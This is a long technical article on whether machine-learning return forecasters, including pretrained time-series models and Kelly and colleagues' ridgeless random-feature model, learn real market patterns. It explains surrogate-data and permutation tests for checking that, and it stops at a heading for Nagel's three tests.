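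A high score also doesn't show the direction of an input's effect. Last month's return could rank first because returns tend to continue or because they tend to reverse, so Gu and colleagues varied the inputs and plotted the forecasts. Forecasts rose with the past year's return, as in momentum. In a network with three hidden layers, they fell as last month's return rose. This reversal was strongest among small companies, and among large ones it appeared mainly after gains.

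Gu and colleagues also ran a spanning regression, in which the four-layer network's strategy earned 1.76% a month beyond five standard factors and momentum, with a t-statistic of 6.00. These controls did not include short-term reversal, even though last month's return was the most important predictor. The strategy's monthly turnover was 127%, compared with 173% for a pure reversal strategy and 23% for one based on company size. Reversal may therefore account for some of the 1.76%. Gu and colleagues caution that better forecasts do not identify the economic mechanism behind them.

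### Five pretrained forecasters on index futures

Upadhyay tested whether models add anything to their baselines. He took five forecasters pretrained on large collections of time series: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. Without training them further, he gave them the last 400 one-minute values for Nasdaq-100 or S&P 500 futures and had them forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The inputs were prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, or returns over equal amounts of trading rather than time. The five models, four horizons, four kinds of input and two markets made 160 combinations, or cells.

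For each cell, he divided the model's total absolute error by that of the no-change forecast. A forecast counted as an improvement only if this ratio was 0.995 or lower and its whole 95% interval was below 1. He fixed this rule before scoring the models on data from January 2025 to spring 2026. None of the 160 cells passed, and every interval lay entirely above 1, so all the forecasts were measurably worse than the no-change forecast. The best ratios were about 1.007, and the worst was 139, from a model that had to forecast far more steps than its design allows. On 39 later days, in September and October 2026, none of 120 cells passed.

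The models lost mainly because their forecasts were too large. A forecast unrelated to the outcome adds error, and a larger one adds more. In the development data, Upadhyay rescaled the forecasts made from returns by whatever factor best fitted the outcomes. The best ratios were then close to 1, with a low of 0.9965, but the forecasts had almost no information about direction. Ridge regression on the same kinds of input scored between 0.994 and 1.002. None of the models improved on ridge regression in 80 comparisons.

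Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) were somewhat more positive about individual stocks in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*. The pretrained models were strong competitors when data was scarce, but their gains over a random walk were few and small, and statistically clear in only a minority of cases.

Upadhyay tested Kronos-small separately because it accepts only full price records, which give each minute's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the volume traded. Its makers had pretrained it on more than 12 billion financial records of this kind, but its error at 30 minutes was 1.72 times that of a no-change forecast. The ratio was 1.10 for a version he trained from scratch on Nasdaq futures, and it rose to 1.99 when he trained the pretrained version further. Training on financial data clearly changed the forecasts, but none of the three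 versions beat the no-change forecast.

One model, Moirai, forecast volatility better than HAR at five minutes, but worse than a simple EWMA of volatility. Upadhyay scored the forecasts with QLIKE, a loss that penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. Moirai's loss was 0.971 times HAR's on the Nasdaq contract and 0.981 times on the S&P 500 contract, and both results met the criterion he had set in advance. This version of Moirai received returns divided by the EWMA, and the procedure multiplied its output by the same EWMA. The EWMA alone had losses of 0.955 and 0.968 times HAR's. In a direct comparison, Moirai's loss was 1.6% and 1.4% higher than the EWMA's, and both differences were statistically clear. Without the EWMA as a baseline, Moirai would have appeared to have learned something about volatility.

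Results for the daily forecasts were less clear. Kronos-small's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's Nasdaq return, close to the 0.133 in the development data. Trading on the direction of the forecasts earned $4,682 per contract, while holding the contract earned $13,587. The correlation then fell to −0.008 over the next 119 sessions. On the S&P 500, the correlation was 0.228 in the later data, and the trades also beat the simple alternatives. Upadhyay reported the S&P 500 result but did not count it as a finding, because it was one of four results and the main test had already failed.

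### Placebo data and planted signals

A model could fail to predict real returns because they contain no pattern or because it cannot find the pattern. Upadhyay used artificial data to separate the two explanations. Price windows with random signs served as a placebo. Forecasts on these windows were about as large as those on real data, and so were their errors. Kronos-small draws 20 possible price paths for each forecast, and on real data about 18 of the 20 typically pointed the same way. The actual moves were far less predictable than this agreement suggests.

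He then planted a signal of known strength. He kept the size of every one-minute return but replaced the signs so that each matched the previous one with probability 0.5 + δ. At δ = 0.3, for example, a rise follows a rise 80% of the time. For comparison, he included an "oracle", a forecaster given the planted rule, and a ridge regression fitted to data from the same process. A forecaster counted as detecting the signal if it had lower absolute error than the no-change forecast, significantly lower squared error, and a significant positive rank correlation with the outcomes. The table gives the number of detections in 11 runs.

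| Market and horizon | Sign repeated | Oracle | Ridge | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These counts make the models look worse than they were. In the runs at 80% repetition and five minutes, TiRex and Chronos-2 had rank correlations of about 0.22 with the outcomes, around two thirds of the oracle's, but they mostly failed the squared-error condition. At 30 minutes their correlation was only 0.03, and their errors were larger than those of the no-change forecast.

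Some of that decline is unavoidable. The expected sign k minutes ahead is (2δ)^k times the current sign, or 0.6^k at δ = 0.3. The predictable part of the total move therefore never exceeds 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1.5 one-minute moves, while the unpredictable part keeps growing with the horizon. If all moves were the same size, the best possible correlation would be about 0.38 at 5 minutes and 0.14 at 30. The oracle's correlations were close, at 0.33 to 0.36 and 0.13 to 0.15. The models' correlations fell from two thirds of what was achievable to about a fifth, so the models failed to use information that was still present. The comparison with ridge is less fair to the models, because ridge was trained on the planted process and they were not.

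With the planted signals, even the oracle rarely passed the test when signs repeated less than about 60% of the time. The study would therefore probably have missed a real pattern of that strength, though such a pattern would be large for a liquid market. Upadhyay also could not rule out a profitable pattern. He calculated how much a trader might earn by following the direction of each forecast, and the upper end of the 95% interval was above trading costs for 60% of the Nasdaq cells and 29% of the S&P 500 cells. The 0-in-160 result shows only that the forecasts were worse than no-change as the models issued them, not that they contain no information.

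### A rank measure that rewards mean reversion

The rank correlation within each day, which gave an untrained mean-reversion rule a score of +0.348, has a bias that Upadhyay derived exactly. Take n forecasts in a day. The price P_t is a random walk whose steps e have variance σ². The forecast is x_t = −P_t, so a high price leads to a low forecast, and the outcome is the next step, y_t = e_(t+1). The covariance within the day is

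Cov = (1/n) Σ x_t y_t − x̄ȳ

where x̄ and ȳ are the day's averages. The first term is zero on average, because the next step is independent of the current price. The second term multiplies the two averages, so it pairs every forecast x_s with every outcome y_t of the day:

x̄ȳ = (1/n²) Σ_s Σ_t x_s y_t

If forecast s comes later than forecast t, the price P_s already includes the step e_(t+1). The product x_s y_t then averages −σ². For all other pairs it averages zero. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which s is later, so

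E[Cov] = −(1/n²) · (−σ² n(n − 1)/2) = σ²(n − 1)/(2n)

With 12 forecasts a day, as in the 30-minute test, this is about 0.46σ². It approaches σ²/2 as n grows, so making more forecasts does not remove it. Dividing by the expected standard deviations within the day gives a correlation of roughly √(1.5/(n + 1)), or 0.34 for n = 12, so a rule with no forecasting ability gets a score that most analysts would find impressive.

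The bias can also be negative. A rule that follows the last 60 minutes of price movement has a negative expected covariance, and it scored −0.119 on real data and −0.133 on simulated random walks. On this measure, models that forecast reversion would score higher than models that forecast momentum, even in a market with neither.

The reversion rule still scored an average of +0.331, about 95% of its original score, over 200 runs in which the real returns had random signs. In 9% of those runs, it scored at least as high as on the real data. At 120 minutes, the average was +0.577, against a real score of +0.604. The small differences from the real scores could be chance, though the test cannot prove that they are zero. Simulated random walks with constant volatility gave only +0.303 at 30 minutes, so the changing volatility of real markets adds to the bias. The main results for Kronos use a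 different measure, which compares predicted and actual prices along a single forecast path. That measure showed no such bias on random walks.

The study covers two closely related American index futures over less than four years, and Kronos is the only model Upadhyay trained himself. He logged and time-stamped his analysis plan on his own computer, which is weaker than registering it with a third party, and he did not keep the earlier versions. These limitations do not affect the derivation of the bias, but the failure of the forecasts may not extend to other assets or to models trained for them.

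### Training on financial returns

Rahimikia and colleagues did train models for the task. They forecast next-day returns for American stocks from 2001 to 2023, bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. Their baseline was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and was trained on the same past returns. With 512 days of input, CatBoost reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before trading costs, compared with 5.42 for a version of Chronos trained from scratch on financial data and 2.92 for the public version. Training the public version further on financial data lowered its ratio to −0.32.

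Their results at shorter input lengths give better evidence of the training data's effect. With 5 or 21 days of input, the stocks that public Chronos models forecast to do best did worst, whatever the model's size. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the models forecast recent moves to continue, although daily returns tend to reverse. With 21 days of input, the small Chronos trained from scratch on American stock returns had a Sharpe ratio of +2.56, while the public model of the same size ranked stocks backwards. Size therefore cannot explain the difference, and the most likely cause is the training data.

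Adding more data also helped some models, and artificial data helped one of them almost as much as financial data. With 512 days of input, a small version of TimesFM had a Sharpe ratio of 3.61 after training on American returns and 3.30 after training on global returns. When Rahimikia and colleagues added up to 153 monthly characteristics of each company to the global returns, the ratio rose to 7.62. It was 7.07 when they instead added the same amount of artificial series, drawn at random from a generator with no financial content. The gain from adding financial data therefore does not show that the model learned the regularities in those data.

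Almost all the models in the study had a larger squared error than a forecast of zero, including many that ranked stocks well. The public version of one model, Toto, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 and an R² of −111%. This is possible because the portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts, while R² also depends on their size. Suppose an ideal forecast m explains a share ρ of the variance in returns, and a model outputs c·m. The model ranks stocks exactly as m does for any positive c, but its R² is (2c − c²)ρ. With ρ = 0.1% and c = 30, that is −84%. Upadhyay's models also made forecasts that were too large, but rescaling them revealed almost no directional information. We therefore can't tell from a poor score against a no-change forecast whether a model's forecasts contain useful information.

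It is less clear what pattern the successful rankings relied on. A linear regression on only the last five daily returns earned about 45% a year before costs, close to CatBoost's 47% with 512 days, although its returns were more volatile. With 512 days of input, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest. Rahimikia and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which Stefan Nagel found a Sharpe ratio of 8.44 for a simple daily reversal strategy. His result is not directly comparable because he used transaction prices, which include bid-ask bounce, and covered different stocks and years. Even so, short-term reversal in small stocks is the obvious candidate. A spanning regression with a daily reversal strategy as a control would test this explanation.

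Trading costs removed most of the profit. A charge of 0.2% a day on all positions reduced CatBoost's ratio from 6.39 to −0.47. The ratio for TimesFM with artificial training data, the best of the main models Rahimikia and colleagues compared, fell to 0.06.

### What a match with a simple rule proves

If a model's forecasts closely follow a simple rule, the rule describes them well. A user can predict the forecasts with the rule, and they need no more complicated explanation. But the match does not show how the forecasts arose. Equal scores show even less, because two forecasters can have the same average error and disagree on most individual cases.

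The origin of the pattern in Moirai's volatility forecasts is fairly clear because Upadhyay knew that the input contained the EWMA and that the procedure multiplied the output by it. Comparing scores alone did not reveal this. If Moirai had received raw prices and done no better than the EWMA, it might have learned to compute a running average itself.

Even a reversal rule could profit for more than one reason. Döbelt, whose network also showed short-term reversal, cites research that attributes a substantial part of reversal profits to some stocks moving before others, and later work that attributes the profits to dealers absorbing temporary buying and selling pressure. A network that matched a reversal rule exactly could have picked up either effect.

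Kronos-small's intraday forecasts closely followed the rule that the price returns to its recent average. Kronos may have learned this from the billions of price records it was trained on. But its procedure normalises each window of prices before the network processes it. If that step subtracts the window's average, as normalisation usually does, zero represents the average price. A network whose outputs tend toward zero would then forecast a return to the average whatever its training data. Running the same procedure with an untrained network, or with one trained on random walks, could distinguish these explanations.

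## Shuffled and artificial data: what each kind keeps and destroys

Random walks contain no tendency to revert. If a network trained on many of them still forecasts reversion, the reversion must come from somewhere other than its training data. Random walks are a simple kind of surrogate data. Other kinds keep more of the real series, and what they keep determines what a comparison with them can show. Upadhyay gave each price move a random sign, which kept its size but removed any pattern in direction. Shuffling the moves instead would also have removed volatility clustering, and a changed score could have come from either loss.

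### The least interesting explanation

Physicists developed the method to check claims of chaos, meaning irregular behaviour that comes from a simple deterministic rule. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) start with a null hypothesis, which is an uninteresting explanation such as "the values are independent". They then choose a statistic, generate many artificial series that fit the null hypothesis, and compute the statistic on each one to get the null distribution. If the value for the real series lies far outside this distribution, the null hypothesis is not enough to explain the series.

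*Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) describes the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. In one example, Schreiber and Schmitz generated a series with the rule x_n = 0.9x_(n−1) + noise, then cubed every value, which turned moderate peaks into spikes. The sudden bursts in this series might suggest a large group of brain cells firing in synchrony, but surrogates with the same values and the same autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past) show the same bursts.

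Surrogates can also expose a faulty measurement. Theiler and colleagues estimated the dimension of a series from a system known to be chaotic. Simple chaos has a low dimension, and when they sampled the series very finely, the estimate settled at a low value. But it did the same for random surrogates with matching autocorrelation, so the low estimate was not evidence of chaos. The estimates were low because neighbouring values were so alike. With coarser sampling and a better algorithm, the real series differed clearly from its surrogates.

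If the real series does not stand out from its surrogates, the null hypothesis may be true or the statistic may be unable to detect the difference. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 1,560 monthly values of a climate index with 99 surrogates, and a nonlinear predictor did no better on the real series. They still thought it most likely that the climate process is nonlinear and that one monthly series captures too little of it.

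### Seven constructions

The table shows what each construction does to a series of returns. The wild bootstrap and label shuffling apply to a model's training targets, the values it learns to predict from its inputs.

| Construction | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Full permutation | The exact set of returns | All order, including momentum, reversal and volatility clustering |
| Block permutation | The returns, and most patterns shorter than a block | Patterns longer than a block |
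| Random signs | The size of every return, in order, and so volatility clustering | Average drift, momentum and reversal |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, variance and autocorrelation, and so momentum and reversal | Volatility clustering and extreme values |
| IAAFT | The exact set of returns and, approximately, their autocorrelation | Volatility clustering |
| Wild bootstrap | The predictions of a chosen null model and the size of each error, in order | Any predictability beyond the null model |
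| Label shuffling | All inputs and the exact set of targets | The link between inputs and targets |

A surrogate is useful for testing a pattern if it destroys that pattern but keeps the more ordinary features that could produce the same statistic. Phase randomisation can be used to test for volatility clustering but not for momentum in a single asset, because that momentum is a form of autocorrelation, which the surrogates keep. Random signs can be used to test for momentum but not for volatility clustering.

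The result of block permutation depends on the length of the blocks. Shuffling one-month blocks would destroy most twelve-month momentum, but shuffling five-year blocks would leave most of it intact. A researcher who used five-year blocks could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's momentum does not come from the data.

Stocks tend to rise and fall together, and shuffling each stock separately destroys this link as well as the order in time. A researcher can keep the link by applying the same permutation of dates to every stock, or the same random sign to all stocks on each date.

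### Phase randomisation and IAAFT

A Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes and moves the peaks at random. For a series s_0, …, s_(N−1), it works as follows.

1. Compute S_k = (1/√N) Σ_n s_n e^(2πikn/N) for every frequency k.
2. Keep each amplitude |S_k| and replace its phase with a random angle α_k between 0 and 2π. Give the frequency −k the angle −α_k so that the result is a real number, and leave the zero frequency, which holds the mean, unchanged.
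3. Transform back: s̄_n = (1/√N) Σ_k |S_k| e^(iα_k) e^(−2πikn/N).

The amplitudes determine the autocorrelation, so the surrogate keeps the original's autocorrelation. Large moves cluster where many waves reinforce each other, and random phases break up that alignment. A sum of many waves with random phases is also close to normally distributed, so the surrogate lacks the extreme returns typical of markets. A statistic sensitive to extremes could therefore differ between real and surrogate data for reasons unrelated to order.

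The iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT) corrects this. It shuffles the real values at random, then gives the shuffled series the Fourier amplitudes of the real one. This changes the values, so the next step restores the real ones by rank, replacing the largest current value with the largest real value, and so on. That slightly disturbs the amplitudes, so the procedure repeats both adjustments until the order of the values stops changing. An older version without the repetition, AAFT, can distort the autocorrelation. Schreiber and Schmitz found that in a record of a patient's breathing, AAFT weakened the main rhythm and strengthened faster and slower ones.

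Both methods treat the series as a loop in which the last value leads back to the first. If those two values are far apart, the loop contains a jump, which phase randomisation spreads over the whole surrogate as fine roughness. In a simulated series of 1,500 points, Schreiber and Schmitz removed the visible roughness by using a stretch of 1,350 points whose ends matched. A stock price that doubles over the sample has the same problem, which is a good reason to randomise returns instead of prices.

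### The wild bootstrap

Random signs remove every pattern in direction. The wild bootstrap lets a researcher keep one pattern and test for another, for example to check whether a model learned six-month momentum beyond the one-month reversal already known to be in the data.

1. Fit a null model that contains only the known pattern. For each period t, record its prediction m_t and its error e_t = y_t − m_t, where y_t is the actual return.
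2. Draw an independent random number v_t with mean 0 and variance 1 for each period. The simplest choice is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Create the artificial return y*_t = m_t + v_t·e_t.
4. Retrain the model under study on the artificial returns and compute the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

Large errors stay large and keep their original dates, so most of the volatility clustering survives. If the null model always predicts zero and v_t is +1 or −1, the procedure randomly flips the signs of the returns. The researcher can keep the original inputs or rebuild them from the artificial returns. Rebuilding makes the artificial history consistent, because each day's return then also appears among the next day's inputs. Stefan Nagel used a wild bootstrap to examine where a market-timing model's momentum came from.

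### A false positive for momentum

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's return as b times today's, and training on 1,000 days gives b = 0.07. A positive b means the model forecasts momentum. To judge whether it learned a real regularity, we need to know how often the same training would give a b of at least 0.07 if returns had no momentum.

Suppose 800 of the days are calm, with moves of 1%, and 200 are turbulent, with moves of 3%. The turbulent days come in a few long spells, but each day's move is equally likely to be up or down, regardless of the moves before it. These returns have strong volatility clustering and no momentum.

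The fitted b is approximately the sum of the products of consecutive returns, divided by the sum of squared returns. The divisor is 800·1 + 200·9 = 2,600. Each product is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the squared products.

In the real order, a turbulent day almost always follows another turbulent day, so about 200 products are ±9 and 800 are ±1. The variance of their sum is 200·81 + 800·1 = 17,000, so the standard deviation of b is √17,000/2,600 = 0.050.

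A full permutation scatters the turbulent days, so on average only about 40 products are ±9, while 320 are ±3 and 640 are ±1. The variance of their sum falls to 40·81 + 320·9 + 640·1 = 6,760, and the standard deviation of b falls to 0.032. The shuffled series therefore make a slope of 0.07 look rarer than it is.

To run the test, the researcher builds 199 surrogates, retrains the model on each, and computes

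p = (1 + number of surrogates with b ≥ 0.07) / (199 + 1)

The table shows the results to expect from each construction.

| | Full permutation | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of b | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Surrogates with b of at least 0.07 | 3 of 199 | 16 of 199 |
| p | 4/200 = 0.02 | 17/200 = 0.085 |

At the usual 5% threshold, momentum is significant under the permutation test but not under the random-sign test. Over many such samples, the permutation test would give a false positive for momentum about 15% of the time, three times its stated error rate. Shuffling only the targets causes the same problem, because it also separates large inputs from large targets.

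The formula adds 1 because the real series counts as one of the 200. If the null hypothesis is true, each of the 200 series is equally likely to have the largest b, so the smallest possible p is 1/200 = 0.005. By the same reasoning, Schreiber and Schmitz recommend at least 19 surrogates for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 39 for a two-sided one. Theiler and colleagues instead measured the distance between the real value and the surrogate mean in standard deviations, which takes less computation but relies on a roughly normal null distribution. With either method, the researcher has to choose the statistic before seeing how well it separates the real data from the surrogates.

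Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, worked out the problem with full permutation in general. For n uncorrelated returns whose directions are independent coin tosses, the variance of the estimated autocorrelation is about 1/n multiplied by

E[r_t² · r_(t+1)²] / σ⁴

where σ² is the variance of returns. This factor is 1 if returns are independent and larger if big moves cluster. In the example above it is 17,000/6,760, or about 2.5. The permutation test always assumes 1, and a longer sample does not help.

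In one of Romano and Tirlea's examples, a two-sided shuffle test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 83% of the time in long series. Each value is the product of five consecutive numbers from a series of independent, normally distributed random numbers, so neighbouring values share four of their five factors. This makes the variance of the sample correlation 3⁴ = 81 times what shuffling implies. Romano and Tirlea also show that if the true correlation is slightly negative, the test can find a significant positive correlation almost half the time, so a researcher could report momentum in a market where returns tend to reverse.

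One proposed fix is to keep the permutation but change the statistic. In each series, real or shuffled, the estimated autocorrelation is divided by an estimate of its standard error that allows for clustering. The real slope of 0.07 becomes 0.07/0.050 = 1.4, and the shuffled slopes now have a standard deviation of about 1, so p is about 0.08, close to the random-sign result. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) extends the approach to regression. In its simulations with normally distributed data, the error rate was close to the stated rate with as few as 50 observations, even under strong dependence. With very heavy tails, the error rate improved more slowly as the sample grew. Returns have heavy tails, so random signs may be safer for short financial samples.

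Randomizing the signs of returns removes their average drift, so a steadily rising market can look like momentum unless the researcher first subtracts the mean return. It also removes the tendency of stock markets to become more volatile after falls. A statistic that responds to this tendency could differ between the real and surrogate data even without momentum.

### Shuffling before training and shuffling at test time

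The slope test retrained the model on every surrogate, which changes the training data D in S(A, D, X, M). Researchers often shuffle only the test inputs X of a model that is already trained. This takes much less compute but tests something different, because D stays the same.

Suppose two models buy an asset after its price has risen. One is a fixed, untrained rule, and the other is a regression that learned a positive slope from data with real momentum.

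| | Fixed rule | Trained regression |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on returns with random signs, test on real returns | Still buys after rises | Slope falls to about zero and is negative about half the time |
| Train on real returns, test on returns with random signs | Still buys after rises, but no longer profits | Still buys after rises, but no longer profits |

Only retraining can show whether a model learned a pattern from its training data. If the pattern disappears after training on surrogate data and reliably returns after retraining on the real data, the model learned it from the real data. If the pattern persists after training on surrogates, it comes from the method, the test inputs or the measurement. The training on real data has to be repeated because a network's random starting weights can also change the result.

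Test-time shuffling shows whether a trained model uses the order of its inputs. Shuffling the last twelve returns doesn't change a forecast equal to their average, but it does change one that gives more weight to recent returns. Upadhyay's random-sign windows were a test of this kind. Such tests don't show where the model's weights came from. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because shuffled inputs may be unlike anything in the training data and the model may handle them badly for that reason alone.

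Retraining is expensive for large models, although researchers have even pretrained language models on text with its words in random order.

### Networks can fit random labels

A network retrained on surrogates can look successful if the researcher measures how well it fits its training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image a random label, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an Inception network scored as follows.

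| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random guessing would score 10% on new images. The network had memorised the labels using the same training settings. On ImageNet, another Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. A perfect fit was still possible when random pixels replaced the images.

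These networks have enough parameters to store the labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any set of labels for n examples with d inputs each. Penalising large weights did not usually prevent memorisation, though one network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels with such a penalty.

If training accuracy were the statistic in a surrogate test here, the p-value would be 1, because accuracy would be 100% on every surrogate as well as on the real data. Accuracy on new images would give the smallest possible p-value. Similarly, if a forecasting network fits its training returns exactly, its outputs on the training days show whatever momentum those returns contain, even if one shuffle produced that momentum by chance.

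*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why networks flexible enough to fit noise still do well on new natural images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks used the remaining real labels and memorised the random ones, so the ability to fit noise does not mean that a network only memorises.

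A network trained on random labels still learns from its inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the network's weights align with the main directions of variation in the images, and that this can speed up later training on other images. A pattern that remains after the labels are shuffled may therefore still come from the inputs in the training data. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the inputs too, or examine an untrained network.

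### Surrogates for brain recordings

Neuroscientists face the same question about patterns across many neurons. When a monkey reaches for a target, the combined activity of its motor cortex traces rotations, which some researchers interpret as a mechanism for generating movement. But the rotations might follow from simpler features: each neuron's activity changes smoothly, neurons are correlated with each other, and similar movements produce similar activity.

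In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham tested whether covariances across neurons, time and experimental conditions could explain the rotations in motor cortex recordings. Their method, tensor maximum entropy, generates artificial data that keeps these three sets of covariances but is otherwise as random as possible. The rotations were stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial data, so the covariances did not explain them. Shuffling the recordings would have been a much weaker test because it would also have destroyed their smoothness.

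The result also depends on the number of signals analyzed. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied the same surrogates, drawing 1,000 sets, and found significant rotations in the neural recordings. The rotations were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result for the muscles could have been due to the small number of signals, so the researchers compared muscles with equally small samples of neurons instead.

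Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Linked Structure of Network Evolution*, used two kinds of surrogates on brain scans of 20 people who practised a finger-movement task for six weeks. They looked for groups of connections between brain regions that strengthened and weakened together. Real connections varied together more than independently permuted ones. But permutation also removes the slow drifts that can make unrelated series look correlated, so they also used phase randomisation, which keeps each region's autocorrelation. Groups in the surrogates never had more than three members, while those in the real data varied widely in size and some were much larger, so mean, variance and autocorrelation do not explain the large groups. Ordinary correlation between regions still might, if each region received its own random phases, because that would have removed the correlation from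 the surrogates.

In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026) used a linear regression to reconstruct the signal at one electrode from the simultaneous signals at other electrodes. They trained and tested this model on each of three kinds of surrogate data and scored the reconstructions by distance correlation, a measure of dependence that ranges from 0 to 1.

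| Data | Electrodes on the scalp | Electrodes inside the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.553 |
| Phase-shuffled | 0.124 | 0.181 |
| IAAFT | 0.184 | 0.232 |
| Block-shuffled | 0.160 | 0.201 |

Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani conclude that the model relies on structure across time and across electrodes. The drop in score supports only the claim about electrodes. The regression uses a single moment at a time, so rearranging the moments identically for every electrode would leave its score essentially unchanged. But their procedure randomised each electrode separately, which also destroyed the match between electrodes at each moment that the model relies on. All three surrogates destroy this match, so their agreement adds little.

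Schreiber and Schmitz describe a version that avoids the problem by shifting the phases of all the signals by the same random angle at each frequency. This preserves the correlations between signals, which depend only on phase differences. A linear regression depends mainly on those correlations, so its score would probably stay close to 0.908 on such surrogates, even though every signal would have a different shape over time.

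## The dispute over where a market-timing model's momentum came from

Small differences between surrogates are also central to a recent dispute in finance. Two sides ran the same forecasting model on artificial predictors. The model's profits disappeared with one set of predictors and barely changed with the other, because each set kept different properties of the real predictors.

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) presents the model, which was built to time the American stock market. Each month it forecasts the market's return over the next month, and the investor takes a position proportional to the forecast. The inputs are 15 predictors that finance researchers have long used, including the dividend-price ratio, inflation, interest rates and last month's market return.

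Kelly and his co-authors expanded these 15 predictors into 12,000 *random Fourier features*. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. They regressed market returns on the features using only the previous 12 months of data, made one forecast, moved the window forward a month and started again.

A regression with 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations has infinitely many exact solutions. *Ridgeless regression* picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, expected performance keeps improving as features are added beyond the number of observations, contrary to the textbook warning that such a model will fail on new data. More features can approximate an unknown relationship more closely. They also leave more exact solutions to choose from, so the chosen solution has smaller coefficients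 and its forecasts fluctuate less.

The results on data from 1926 to 2020 seemed to confirm the theory. In a later presentation, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the strategy and a t-statistic of 2.9 for its return beyond a fixed market holding. The strategy also cut its position before 14 of 15 recessions, and the original paper concludes that such strategies "learn to divest leading up to NBER recessions" (the NBER dates American recessions).

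Most of the 15 predictors change slowly and monthly returns are very noisy, so economists had assumed that finding a link between them takes decades of data. Other papers quickly challenged the claim that 12 months were enough. In *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, Brown (2025) counted at least six.

### Why the forecast is a weighted sum of 12 returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the regression computes. Let Z be a table with one row for each of the 12 training months and one column for each feature. Let r be the 12 returns and z the current features. The smallest exact solution is

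b = Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹r

and the forecast is

z′b = w′r, where w′ = z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹

The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The weights w depend on the products of the current features with those of each past month (z′Z′) and the products of the past months' features with each other (ZZ′).

Those products measure similarity. Each random weighting ω contributes a cosine and a sine, and for two months with predictors x and u, the pair contributes

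cos(γω′x)·cos(γω′u) + sin(γω′x)·sin(γω′u) = cos(γω′(x − u))

Kelly and colleagues drew ω from a normal distribution and set γ to 2. Averaged over thousands of draws, the cosine comes close to the Gaussian kernel exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two months' predictors. The kernel equals 1 when the predictors are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.14 at a distance of 1. The 12,000 features affect the forecast only through the 12 similarities between the current month and the past months and the 66 similarities among the past months.

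However, Kelly and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation within the 12-month window, which changes the products. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proved that the standardised features no longer approximate a Gaussian kernel, and found average deviations of more than 40%. Nagel had no exact formula for the standardised version either, but he found that adding 0.69 times the average similarity to each of the 12 similarities closely reproduced the model. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's, and the weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99.

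A two-month window shows what these formulas do with slow-moving predictors. Suppose the squared distance between months grows in proportion to the time between them, as it does on average for a random walk. If months one apart have similarity ρ, months two apart have similarity ρ². With Nagel's correction, the forecast is then

1.345ρ × (latest return) + 0.345ρ × (return before that)

Both weights are positive and the latest return gets about four times as much weight, so the forecast follows momentum. If the predictors typically move by 0.5 a month, ρ is 0.61 and the weights are 0.82 and 0.21. If they move by 1, ρ is 0.14 and the weights are only 0.18 and 0.05. The same recent returns therefore lead to a much smaller position when the predictors are volatile. (Nagel fitted the 0.69 to 12-month windows, so the exact figures are only illustrative.)

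The returns themselves have almost no influence on the weights. They affect the weights only because last month's market return is one of the 15 predictors. Even if returns had reversed every month of the past year, the latest return would still get a large positive weight.

A model can still learn when its weights depend only on the predictors, as they do in any ordinary linear regression. With decades of data, a regression of this kind could reasonably learn what high or low dividend-price ratios imply by finding past months with a ratio close to today's and averaging the returns that followed. With 12 months of data, the closest match is nearly always last month, so the regression averages recent returns whether or not they predict anything.

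### Nagel's three tests

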